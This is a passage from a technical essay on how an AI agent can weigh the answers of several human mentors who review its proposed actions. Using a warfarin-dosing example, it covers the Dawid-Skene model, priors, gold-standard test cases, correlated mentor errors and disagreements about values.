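The agent repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. No round ever lowers the likelihood.

### One round by hand

Suppose the three warfarin mentors have all judged the same 200 proposals, half of them harmful. The counts below are what their true accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 would produce on average. The agent sees only the answers and the counts.

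| Cardiologist | Family doctor | Pharmacist | Cases | Probability of harm at the start | After one E-step | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 45 | 100% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| harmful | harmful | safe | 21 | 100% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| harmful | safe | harmful | 21 | 100% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| harmful | safe | safe | 13 | 0% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 13 | 100% | 67.9% | 37.7% |
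| safe | harmful | safe | 21 | 0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| safe | safe | harmful | 21 | 0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| safe | safe | safe | 45 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The agent starts by assuming that the majority is always right, so it labels 100 of the cases harmful. The cardiologist called 87 of those harmful and each colleague called 79 harmful, so their first estimated sensitivities are 0.87 and 0.79. Their estimated specificities are also 0.87 and 0.79 because the counts are symmetrical. The colleagues' estimates are too high because their own votes helped decide which answers counted as right.

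The E-step uses these estimates to replace the majority's verdicts with probabilities. When only the cardiologist answers "harmful", the odds of harm are (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)², or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32.1%.

In the M-step, the agent uses the probabilities in the table to re-estimate each mentor's sensitivity. The probabilities still add up to 100 harmful cases. The cardiologist called about 85.2 of them harmful (45 × 0.990 + 42 × 0.870 + 13 × 0.321), so her new sensitivity is 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.74 for each colleague.

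The colleagues' estimates have moved about halfway to the correct value, but the cardiologist's has moved slightly in the wrong direction. Hers begins to rise in the third round. In the seventh, the probability of harm when she alone objects passes 50%, so the agent's best guess switches from the majority's answer to hers. After ten rounds the estimates are 0.876 for her and 0.710 for her colleagues, and they need several dozen more rounds to settle at 0.9 and 0.7. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and an agent that stopped after five rounds would still be following the majority.

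### Where the algorithm can go wrong

If the algorithm starts by giving every case a 50% probability of harm, those probabilities never change. Each mentor appears to answer "harmful" equally often in harmful and safe cases, so the answers carry no information and the next E-step gives 50% again. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, 2011) points out this problem. Starting from the majority vote avoids it.

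Other starting points can lead the algorithm to a local optimum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit but a very different set of estimates would fit the data better. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

Even the best fit does not show which category is which. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 fit the 200 cases exactly as well as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 if the "harmful" and "safe" labels are swapped in every case. More data cannot resolve this, so Hanada and Futami require an outside assumption, for example that one particular mentor says "harmful" more often when a case is harmful than when it is safe. This is reasonable for a cardiologist judging heart drugs, but less so for mentors who might want to mislead the agent.

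The algorithm can also produce unjustified certainty. According to Pullin and colleagues, it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the agent estimates a mentor's sensitivity as 1, a "safe" answer from that mentor reduces the agent's estimated probability of harm to zero, even if ten others object.

Dawid and Skene's example data show how this happens. Five anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale, and one of them rated each patient three times. Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three of 4, yet the model gave a 100% probability that the true category was 4. Zhao and colleagues note that the anaesthetists used category 4 least often and all agreed on it for only one patient, so the data contained little evidence of how well anyone recognised it. Their own method gives patient 36 a 73% chance of being in category 3. But it averages the probabilities implied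 by each anaesthetist's ratings instead of multiplying the evidence together, so it would give less extreme answers even where certainty was justified.

### Hard cases and matters of degree

Some cases are much harder than others, but Dawid and Skene's model gives a mentor the same chance of error on every harmful case. Whitehill and colleagues (2009) built a model called GLAD in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the mentor's ability multiplied by the easiness of the case.

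If a typical case has an easiness of 1, the cardiologist's ability is 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9, and each colleague's is 0.85. On a case with an easiness of 0.25, her accuracy falls to 63% and theirs to 55%. If she alone objects to such a case and the base rate is 50%, the probability of harm is 53%, compared with 62% for a typical case. The agent's best guess still matches the cardiologist's, but the agent should be much less confident in it.

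GLAD uses one number for each mentor's ability, so it can't distinguish a mentor who misses harm from one who raises false alarms. Estimating a case's difficulty takes many answers, and an agent that asks three mentors can hardly tell a hard case from an easy one that somebody got wrong. GLAD also can't represent a case that most competent mentors get wrong, because it assumes their accuracy never falls below 50%, even on the hardest cases.

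Harm is also often a matter of degree. A dose increase may carry a 1%, 4% or 10% risk of a serious bleed, but a model with two categories can only classify each increase as harmful or safe. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studied the case where the true quality of an item varies continuously but the model assumes a few distinct categories. Dawid and Skene's model then converges on estimates that can be less accurate than the best possible ones, however many items there are.

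The model also needs more data than necessary on rating scales, because it ignores the order of the ratings. For a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, while a model that uses the order estimates only five numbers. For yes-or-no answers, the two models need equally many cases, so the agent can avoid this problem by asking only whether an action is harmful.

Ahn tested several methods on ratings that panels of five AI models gave to summaries, dialogue responses and translations. On all three tasks, the Dawid-Skene scores matched human ratings slightly less well than a plain average when there were only 50 items to learn from, but slightly better with the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items. Estimating reliability can therefore give worse results than a plain average when data are scarce, though the number of cases needed might differ for human mentors.

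### How much better than a majority vote?

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared the Dawid-Skene model with a majority vote in a simulation. The simulation had 1,500 yes-or-no items, split evenly between true yeses and true noes, and 12 annotators. Five annotators were experts with accuracies between 85% and 97%, five were mediocre at 58–72%, and two were "adversarial" at 35–50%. Each item received three, five or seven votes. Over 60 runs, the model's accuracy was six to seven percentage points higher than the majority vote's.

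The advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, but 8.7 to 10.8 points when the annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. The larger advantage is encouraging for safety, where mentors who err mostly in one direction are a particular worry.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler rule that a company had used. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for each vote that matches the group's decision and loses 0.1 for each vote that doesn't, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2. With three votes per item, this did no better than a majority vote. Anyone who agrees with the group more than half the time eventually reaches the maximum, so the experts and the mediocre annotators both ended with a median weight of 2.

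The simulation suits the Dawid-Skene model well because the annotators erred independently, no item was harder than another, and each annotator gave 375 to 875 answers on average. A clinic would probably gain less from the model, especially since far fewer than half of its cases are harmful.

### When harm is rare

In the earlier example, the agent escalates 1,000 proposals a year and 50 are harmful. Suppose one mentor judges all 1,000, and the clinic later learns the right answers. If the mentor catches 40 of the 50 harmful cases, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. The clinic estimates specificity from the 950 safe cases, so it knows that figure to within two percentage points.

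This uncertainty can change what the agent should do. Suppose the mentor's specificity is 90%, and the agent should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of harm. If the mentor answers "safe", the chance of harm is 1.8% with a sensitivity of 69% but only 0.5% with a sensitivity of 91%. The agent should therefore block the action if sensitivity is at the low end of the interval and go ahead if it is at the high end, but it can't determine which is right even with a year of perfect records.

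The uncertainty is even greater if nobody learns the right answers. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently checked the X-rays for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Walter and Irwig's model estimated that about 91 of the men (5.4%) had it.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
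| Share of affected men missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error | 11.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| Share of unaffected men flagged | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Standard error | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. Radiologist 1's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%. If Walter and Irwig had known which 91 men were affected, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points instead of 11.2. Not knowing the truth therefore reduced precision as much as discarding five-sixths of the data would have. Comparing each radiologist with the majority would have given radiologist 1 a miss rate of only 14.5%, which would have hidden part of the problem.

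### Testing mentors on gold cases

A gold case has a known right answer, so the agent can use it to test mentors. In the E-step of the Dawid-Skene model, the agent can also fix the probability of harm at 0 or 1 for each gold case and estimate the rest as usual. A few clear cases can then show which category is which.

Measuring a mentor's reliability takes many more. Berend and Kontorovich proved how many test cases are sufficient for the weights in the Nitzan-Paroush rule to be nearly right. Let m be the number of test cases for a mentor with accuracy p, n the number of mentors, ε the largest acceptable error in a weight and δ the acceptable chance that some weight is further off than that. The condition is

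m · min(p, 1 − p) ≥ 3 · (4 / (√(4ε + 1) − 1))² · ln(4n/δ)

With three mentors, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.05, the right side is about 491. A mentor with an accuracy of 0.9 therefore needs about 4,900 gold cases, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 needs about 1,640.

Even that many would guarantee very little. Under these conditions, the theorem shows that the panel's probability of error is at most δ + exp(−(2Φ − εn)²/8Φ), where Φ is the committee potential. For the warfarin mentors, this bound is 0.96, although the panel's probability of error with the right weights is 0.10.

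An ordinary confidence interval gives a much more useful estimate. The standard error of a mentor's log-odds is about 1/√(m·p·(1 − p)). A clinic needs about 170 gold cases to estimate the cardiologist's weight to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, or about 255 to have the same confidence in all three mentors' weights at once. That margin puts her accuracy between 84% and 94%. The theorem requires so many more cases because its inequalities hold for every sample size, while the confidence interval uses an approximation that works well for samples of this size.

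These figures are for accuracy. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.9 as precisely takes about 170 harmful cases. At a base rate of 5%, a clinic would have to establish the truth in about 3,400 escalated cases to find that many, which would take more than three years at 1,000 cases a year. It can save time by collecting harmful cases from old records or other hospitals, because sensitivity depends only on how a mentor answers harmful cases. The test will then contain a far higher share of harmful cases than normal work, and mentors who notice this may become more suspicious than usual.

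A few gold cases can still catch careless workers. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) hired online workers to relabel 15,446 video clips in batches of 20, with two gold cases hidden in each batch. If a worker labeled those two very poorly, the researchers had the whole batch labeled again. They then merged the final labels with the Dawid-Skene model. Two yes-or-no cases would be too few to rank doctors, because a doctor with an accuracy of 0.7 gets both right 49% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 does so 81% of the time.

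Cases with a known answer are also hard to find. A patient who bled after a dose increase may have been unlucky, and if the agent blocked an increase, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Clinics may therefore choose cases where the answer was obvious, which makes mentors look more reliable than they are on the difficult cases that an agent escalates.

When experts decide which answers are correct, their mistakes affect the test. Zverev and colleagues' gold labels were a majority vote of four experts. Walter and Irwig warn against treating a senior clinician as infallible. If a clinic used the cardiologist's answers as the truth, colleagues who are right 70% of the time would appear to be right only 66% of the time.

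### Learning from other mentors

An agent with few test cases can combine them with a prior distribution, which describes how reliable the agent expects a mentor to be before it sees any answers. A prior works much like a set of imaginary earlier cases. Pullin and colleagues' software gives each mentor eight imaginary cases in each true category, with 60% of them answered correctly.

Suppose a new mentor has caught all three harmful gold cases seen so far. The raw estimate of sensitivity is 100%, but adding the eight imaginary cases lowers it to (4.8 + 3)/(8 + 3), or 71%. The user's guide for Stan, the statistical language on which the software runs, suggests a prior equivalent to five right answers out of six, which gives 89%. If this mentor calls an action safe, the agent should block it under the first prior but allow it under the second, given the same specificity, base rate and 1% threshold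 as before. The choice of prior matters much less with more data. If a mentor has caught 40 of 50 harmful cases, the two estimates are 77% and 80%.

Priors also prevent infinite weights. Berend and Kontorovich showed that if a mentor has been right in k of m cases, the best weight is ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)), where α and β are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers that the prior adds to the mentor's record. If α and β are both 1, a mentor who has been right ten times out of ten gets a weight of 2.40. Without a prior, the weight would be infinite, and that mentor would outvote any number of colleagues with finite weights.

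In a simulation with five experts, Berend and Kontorovich compared this rule with two others that use no prior. One calculated log-odds directly from each expert's record, and the other used a cruder weight, the expert's observed accuracy minus one half. The log-odds rule needed about 60 past answers per expert to overtake the cruder one, and the rule with a prior was better than both throughout. That rule had an advantage because its prior exactly matched the way the simulation generated the experts' accuracies.

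A clinic can learn a suitable prior from its other mentors. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the Dawid-Skene model, developed by Paun and colleagues (2018), in which the mentors' error tables vary around a common average. The model estimates both the average and the amount of variation. The more the mentors differ, the more each one's estimate depends on their own record rather than the average. In Paun and colleagues' simulations and examples, this version generally gave better predictions than the original model.

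Suppose a clinic sets a prior, based on the records of its doctors, worth 20 imaginary harmful cases, of which a typical doctor catches 16. A new doctor then catches three out of six. The estimate of the new doctor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 73%, rather than to the 50% observed. This caution is sensible, because a doctor with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch three or fewer out of six about one time in ten. But if the new doctor's true sensitivity is 50%, the estimate will still be about 58% after 60 harmful cases, and a clinic might take years to see that many.

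Pooling mentors' answers also helps less if they all judged the same few harmful cases. If twenty doctors each judge the same six cases, their 120 answers show only how well they recognise those six dangers. A clinic would learn more about how well doctors recognise harm in general by giving them different harmful cases, with enough overlap to compare the doctors.

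## What happens when mentors make the same mistakes?

If mentors tend to make the same mistakes, an agent that treats their answers as independent will trust their agreement too much. It can also misjudge who is reliable, because mentors who share mistakes may look more skilled than they are. Some statistical models account for shared mistakes, but they need more mentors or more known answers than a clinic usually has.

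### Why mistakes overlap

Two careful readers can share most of their mistakes. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers on average. If a second, equally skilled radiologist had missed cancers independently, the pair would have caught about 87%. With a second reader and a consensus discussion, the actual detection rate was 68.6%.

Mentors can all miss the same problem because its signs are easy to overlook or because there are none to see. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes 729 cancer cases in which two screening radiologists had reported an earlier mammogram as normal. Two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier images, knowing where the cancer later appeared. They sorted the cancers into three groups: those the screeners could have seen, those with signs too slight to act on, and those that were invisible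 even in hindsight. A more careful reader might catch cancers in the first group, but finding the invisible ones requires a different test.

Mentors who learned the same outdated guideline will misapply it to the same patients, and mentors who read the same incomplete file will all miss an ulcer it leaves out. Shared working conditions can also cause shared mistakes. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, give the example of three vets of differing skill who examine the same animals. Because they share a workplace, the same limits on time and money can lead them to the same wrong diagnoses.

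People also influence each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites evidence that when forecasters see other people's predictions, their own become more alike and can be less accurate as a group. It adds that many people may now privately consult the same AI system. Three doctors who each ask the same chatbot would look independent to an agent that knew only that they had never spoken to each other.

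The agent's own recommendation may be the most dangerous shared influence. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If three very experienced radiologists saw the same wrong suggestion and otherwise erred independently, at least two of them would be right in only 43% of cases, compared with 92% without it. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions to build their trust, so the effect in a clinic may differ. Still, mentors who are asked to approve an agent's proposed dose may confirm its mistake.

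Showing mentors the AI's reasoning may not help when its answer is biased. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from an AI model often kept their first diagnosis or changed to a worse one. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, though the estimates were very imprecise.

AI help can also make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied people diagnosing cancer with and without AI. Without it, they were right 67.8% of the time on average. Committees formed from their answers were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. When people had AI help during the task, a score for shared errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7, presumably because the AI was right about many of the cases that had misled everyone. An agent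 can't count on this benefit, because it asks mentors about the cases it can't judge itself.

### One opinion counted three times

Suppose the cardiologist says that the higher warfarin dose is harmful, while the family doctor, the pharmacist and a nurse all say it is safe. She is right 90% of the time and each of the others 70%, and half of all proposals are harmful. If all four judge independently, the odds that the dose is safe are

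(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.41

which is a probability of 58.5%, so the agent should side with the three colleagues.

Now suppose the three colleagues all rely on the same summary of the patient's file and always give the same answer. Their three votes are then a single piece of evidence, and the odds are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.26

or a probability of 20.6%. The agent should follow the cardiologist, even though it had everyone's accuracy right from the start.

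The mistake also matters when harm is rare. At a base rate of 5%, the true probability of harm is 16.9%, but an agent that assumes independence estimates it at 3.6%. If harm is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking the increase, the agent should block any increase with more than a 9% chance of harm. Because its estimate is below 9%, it would wrongly raise the dose.

If an agent treats mentors who always agree as independent, adding more of them makes it more confident but no more accurate. With ten such mentors who are each right 70% of the time, the agent will be 99.98% sure of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

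Most mentors share only some of their mistakes. If the errors of any two mentors on a panel of n have a correlation of ρ, the share of the panel that is right varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent mentors. With a correlation of 0.3, ten mentors are worth 2.7 independent ones by this measure, and even an enormous panel is worth no more than 3.3.

### Copying can look like skill

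Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of reliability that an agent gets from agreement rates. Take the original three mentors again, but suppose the family doctor and the pharmacist always give the same answer. The cardiologist still agrees with each of them in 66% of cases, while they agree with each other in 100%. In the earlier formula, a₁₂ and a₁₃ are therefore 0.32, and a₂₃ is 1:

- For the cardiologist, 2p − 1 = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, so her estimated accuracy is 0.66.
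- For each colleague, 2p − 1 = √(0.32 × 1 / 0.32) = 1, so their estimated accuracy is 1.

The agent would always follow the two colleagues and be right 70% of the time instead of 90%. It couldn't detect the problem by checking the model's fit, because two perfect colleagues and a cardiologist who is right 66% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of answers.

Much weaker dependence is enough to reverse the ranking. Independent colleagues would agree with each other in 58% of cases. Once they agree in more than 66%, which requires a correlation of only about 0.19 between their errors, the formula ranks them above the cardiologist. Schoneberg and colleagues calculated correlations between 0.17 and 0.49 from published data on two pairs of medical tests. Doctors may differ from laboratory tests, but a correlation of 0.19 is not extreme.

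### Simulations with medical tests

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem, because several tests for an infection can fail for the same reason. They study it by simulating patients whose true condition is known and checking whether a latent class model recovers the tests' error rates.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets for each scenario. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were antibody tests with a typical sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 90%. The fifth was a culture test, which looks for the bacteria themselves, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%.

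In one scenario, the antibody tests tended to miss the same infected people. A model that assumed independence estimated the sensitivities and the antibody tests' specificity with little bias, but it underestimated the culture test's specificity. Its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of datasets, instead of about 95%. As with the cardiologist, the model underestimated the one test that didn't share the others' mistakes. The bias grew as the dependence became stronger.

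Schoneberg and colleagues simulated a case much like that of the cardiologist and her two colleagues, with one good test and two weaker tests that shared many errors. When 40% of 10,000 simulated animals were sick, a model that assumed the tests made errors independently was wrong by up to 20 percentage points. When only 3% were sick, it estimated the good test's sensitivity at 13% instead of the true 90%.

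The simulation's settings explain this figure. Both weak tests flag the same 13% or so of the animals, and nearly nine in ten of those are healthy. If the model treats this group as the sick animals, the good test will appear to miss most of them, because it correctly clears the healthy ones. The good test is positive for about 13% of the group, which matches the model's estimate. A clinic where 5% of escalated cases are harmful could have the same problem if two mentors often raise the same false alarms.

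### Finding the mentors who share mistakes

With four mentors, an agent can test whether the data fit the assumption that the mentors' errors are independent, but if they don't, it may blame the wrong mentors for the mismatch. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, only two of which shared errors, and only in sick patients. They tried 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests by 9.4 percentage points, and in some datasets by about 40.

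A common check compares the correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the fitted model predicts. In these simulations, the check flagged the dependent pair in 12.1% of datasets, but it flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent of each other, in 64.9%.

This happens because the model fits the strongest agreement first. In one setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Tests 1 and 2 agreed in 87% of cases, and every other pair agreed in 82%. The model overestimated the accuracy of tests 1 and 2, so it predicted 86% agreement between them, close to the actual 87%. But it predicted only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which made their actual 82% look suspiciously high. The check reliably identified the right pair only in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2.

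The check flagged no pair of mentors in about 41% of datasets with 500 patients. A clinic should therefore rely more on what it knows about its mentors, such as which of them trained together or share an office, than on a search through their answers.

### Models that allow for shared mistakes

A random-effect model represents dependence by giving each case a hidden number s, which captures whatever makes the case easier or harder for everyone. For harmful cases, the model is

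log-odds that mentor j recognises case i = αⱼ + βⱼ · sᵢ

The variable s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number αⱼ sets how well mentor j does on a typical case, and βⱼ sets how strongly s affects that mentor. If every β is zero, the mentors err independently. Safe cases have a similar equation.

Suppose a mentor recognises 70% of typical harmful cases and has a β of 1. The mentor recognises only 24% of harmful cases with an s of −2, and other mentors with a similar accuracy and β do about as badly. This model can therefore represent a case that fools most competent mentors, but GLAD cannot.

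In Keddie and colleagues' simulation, allowing for dependence among infected people cost little when there was none, with a loss of precision of at most 2%. But they had five tests. With fewer mentors there may not be enough information, as the earlier count of unknowns shows once it includes dependence:

| Mentors | Independent facts | Unknowns if mentors are independent | Unknowns if any pair may be dependent |
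|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

The last column gives each pair one number for harmful cases and another for safe ones. A random-effect model needs fewer numbers, but with three mentors the data can't support even one extra number. When Schoneberg and colleagues fitted dependence terms to three tests, they got very different estimates depending on their starting guesses, all of which fitted the data equally well.

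Extra mentors don't fully solve the problem. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work reporting that data from ten or fewer tests are seldom enough to tell which form of dependence is correct, even though different forms lead to substantially different error rates. A single random effect also cannot describe a panel in which two cardiologists share one set of mistakes and two pharmacists share another.

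A log-linear model can describe such a panel, because it has a separate term for each pair. Let yⱼ be 1 if mentor j answers "harmful" and 0 otherwise. Within each true category, the probability of a set of answers is proportional to

exp(Σⱼ λⱼyⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ λⱼₖyⱼyₖ)

A positive λⱼₖ means that mentors j and k answer "harmful" together more often than independent mentors would.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested this approach on simulations based on studies of four diseases. When they specified the right pairs in advance, the estimates were generally much less biased than when they assumed independence. (In the HIV simulations, assuming independence caused no bias.) But in the simulations of childhood tuberculosis with 2,000 patients, even the correct model overestimated one test's sensitivity by seven percentage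 points on average.

They also tried including every possible pair, with priors that pull weak effects towards zero. With 2,000 patients and the usual 95% criterion, this always found the one dependent pair in the HIV simulations. In the most complex simulations, it found only 13–15% of the real dependencies.

The same kind of model can improve decisions when there are many cases. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, combined yes-or-no answers from six AI models on three tasks, with 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items to learn from:

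| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

The model's pair terms can differ between the two true categories, so when two mentors both warn, their warnings together can count for more or less than the sum of the two separately. If the pair terms are the same in both categories, they cancel out of the comparison, and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote with weights corrected for the overlap between mentors.

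### Is one trusted judge a better standard?

A clinic that can't model dependence still has reason not to treat its best doctor's answers as the truth. Keddie and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. When they treated the culture test as perfect, they underestimated the antibody tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points. The culture test missed 35% of infected people, so about a quarter of the people who tested negative were infected. When the antibody tests correctly detected those infections, the results were counted as false positives.

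The argument is convincing for a reference test that misses a third of infections, but its strength depends on how good the trusted judge is and how much the others copy each other. In the example with two identical colleagues, a clinic that treated the cardiologist as infallible would be right 90% of the time, while one that used the model assuming independence would follow the colleagues and be right 70% of the time. Before using the model's weights, the clinic should check whether the ranking makes sense. If the model rates two close colleagues as perfect and a respected specialist as mediocre, copying is a likely explanation.

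### How to get more independent answers

The easiest remedy is to collect each mentor's answer before the mentor sees anyone else's, including the agent's. The agent can describe the patient, ask which dose the mentor would choose, and only then reveal its own proposal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. The agent should also ask whether a mentor has consulted a chatbot, and which one.

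Asking mentors separately doesn't help if they share training or an incomplete file. The agent therefore needs mentors with different backgrounds and, ideally, different evidence, such as one who reads the file and another who examines the patient. A copy of the family doctor adds nothing, however skilled that doctor is, while an independent mentor who is right only 65% of the time adds or subtracts 0.62 on the log-odds scale. If the clinic can't avoid consulting people who nearly always agree, it should count them as roughly one vote.

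A clinic can use gold cases to measure how much mentors' mistakes overlap, provided the cases are hard enough that mentors get some wrong. Suppose two mentors each miss 30 of 100 harmful gold cases. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss about nine of the same cases. If they miss 20 of the same cases, each mentor misses two-thirds of the harmful cases the other misses. The clinic would learn almost nothing from easy cases, because two mentors who each missed two in 100 would rarely miss the same one even if their mistakes were related. The clinic should keep a separate set of typical cases to measure ordinary accuracy, because mentors' accuracy on the hard cases would be lower than usual.

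People who establish the right answers should not see the agent's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators often adopted an AI model's suggested labels. When the researchers graded AI models against those labels, F1 scores for some labels were as much as 0.56 higher than when they graded against labels from people working without AI.

Error rates measured on gold cases remain useful even if mentors copy each other. The share of cases that a mentor calls harmful is

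a + (b − a) · r

where a is the mentor's false alarm rate, b is their sensitivity and r is the base rate. Hanada and Futami point out that this equation needs no independence, because it involves only one mentor at a time. If the cardiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and she calls 14% of cases harmful, the base rate must be 5%. To combine several mentors' answers about one patient, the agent still has to know how often they err together.

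Knowing the true answers for some cases can matter more than the choice of statistical model. Koukounari and colleagues simulated 250 patients, 8% of them infected, who took five tests with shared errors. Without any known answers, the estimated sensitivities had average errors ranging from −40 to +20 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the true answers for a fifth of the patients, the average error was at most about ten points, whether or not the model allowed for shared errors. In a clinic with 1,000 escalated cases a year, a random fifth would include only about ten harmful ones, so the clinic would still need harmful cases from elsewhere.

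## What if the mentors disagree about values rather than facts?

Every method described so far for weighting mentors by reliability assumes that each case has one right answer, so when two mentors differ, at least one is mistaken. That is reasonable if the question is whether a patient's kidneys are failing. But mentors who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and these methods then treat the less common standard as a lack of skill. An agent needs to find out which kind of disagreement it faces, and if it is about values, someone has to decide whose standard applies.

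### How a strict doctor comes to look unskilled

Suppose all three warfarin mentors can estimate the risk of a serious bleed perfectly. The cardiologist calls a dose increase harmful if the risk is above 2%, while her two colleagues do so only above 5%. In terms of the cost thresholds described earlier, she treats a bleed as 49 times as bad as withholding a useful increase, and they treat it as 19 times as bad. The three judge 1,000 proposals:

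| Risk of a serious bleed | Cases | Cardiologist | Family doctor | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 850 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2–5% | 100 | harmful | safe | safe |
| Above 5% | 50 | harmful | harmful | harmful |

Nobody has made a mistake, but the Dawid-Skene model fits these answers exactly when it treats the two colleagues as perfect and gives the cardiologist a specificity of 89%, which makes 100 of her 150 warnings false alarms. No other estimates fit as well, except the same ones with the two labels swapped. When she alone objects, the model estimates a zero probability of harm, and more cases of the same kind would not change that.

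The result depends on who is on the panel. If the clinic replaces the pharmacist with a second doctor who stops at 2%, the model rates the cardiologist as perfect and estimates that the family doctor misses two-thirds of harmful cases, even though the family doctor's judgements have not changed.

Researchers who work with labelled text have questioned for years whether each item has a single true label. As *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that people still disagree about whether one sentence follows from another when researchers collect more ratings, and that noise alone can't explain the disagreement. Plank called this "human label variation". Supporters of a movement called perspectivism want datasets to keep the differing opinions instead of reducing them to one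 label.

The assumption that a question has a true answer still suits many questions, such as whether a patient will bleed. It also held in the simulation where Beskorovainyi found that the Dawid-Skene model beat a majority vote, because every item had a true label by construction. It doesn't suit the question of whether a 4% risk of bleeding is worth taking, which depends on values.

### What the model does to real safety ratings

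Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to two sets of chatbot conversations from DICES. The first has 350 conversations with at least 104 ratings each, and the second has 990 with at least 58 each. Kohli drew between 3 and 20 ratings per conversation and used them in two ways, by simply counting the "safe" and "unsafe" answers and by running them through the model. Kohli then compared both results with the split of opinion among everyone who had rated the conversation. For the 350 conversations, the results were:

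| Ratings drawn | Distance from the full split, counting | Distance, Dawid-Skene | Correlation with real disagreement, counting | Correlation, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.23 | 5.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 4.29 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The correlation shows how well each method identified the conversations that people disagreed about. Counting was better on both measures at every sample size and in the larger dataset.

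The model assigned more than 99% probability to its answer for 98% of the 350 conversations and 92% of the 990. It estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78–83% of the time but safe ones only 50–61% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Kohli attributes this to the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

The near-certainty comes from multiplying many people's answers as if they were independent evidence about one truth. Suppose sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.55, and safe and unsafe conversations are equally common. If 70 out of 100 people call a conversation unsafe, the model's probability that it is unsafe is above 99.99%, a figure that gives no sign that 30 people disagreed.

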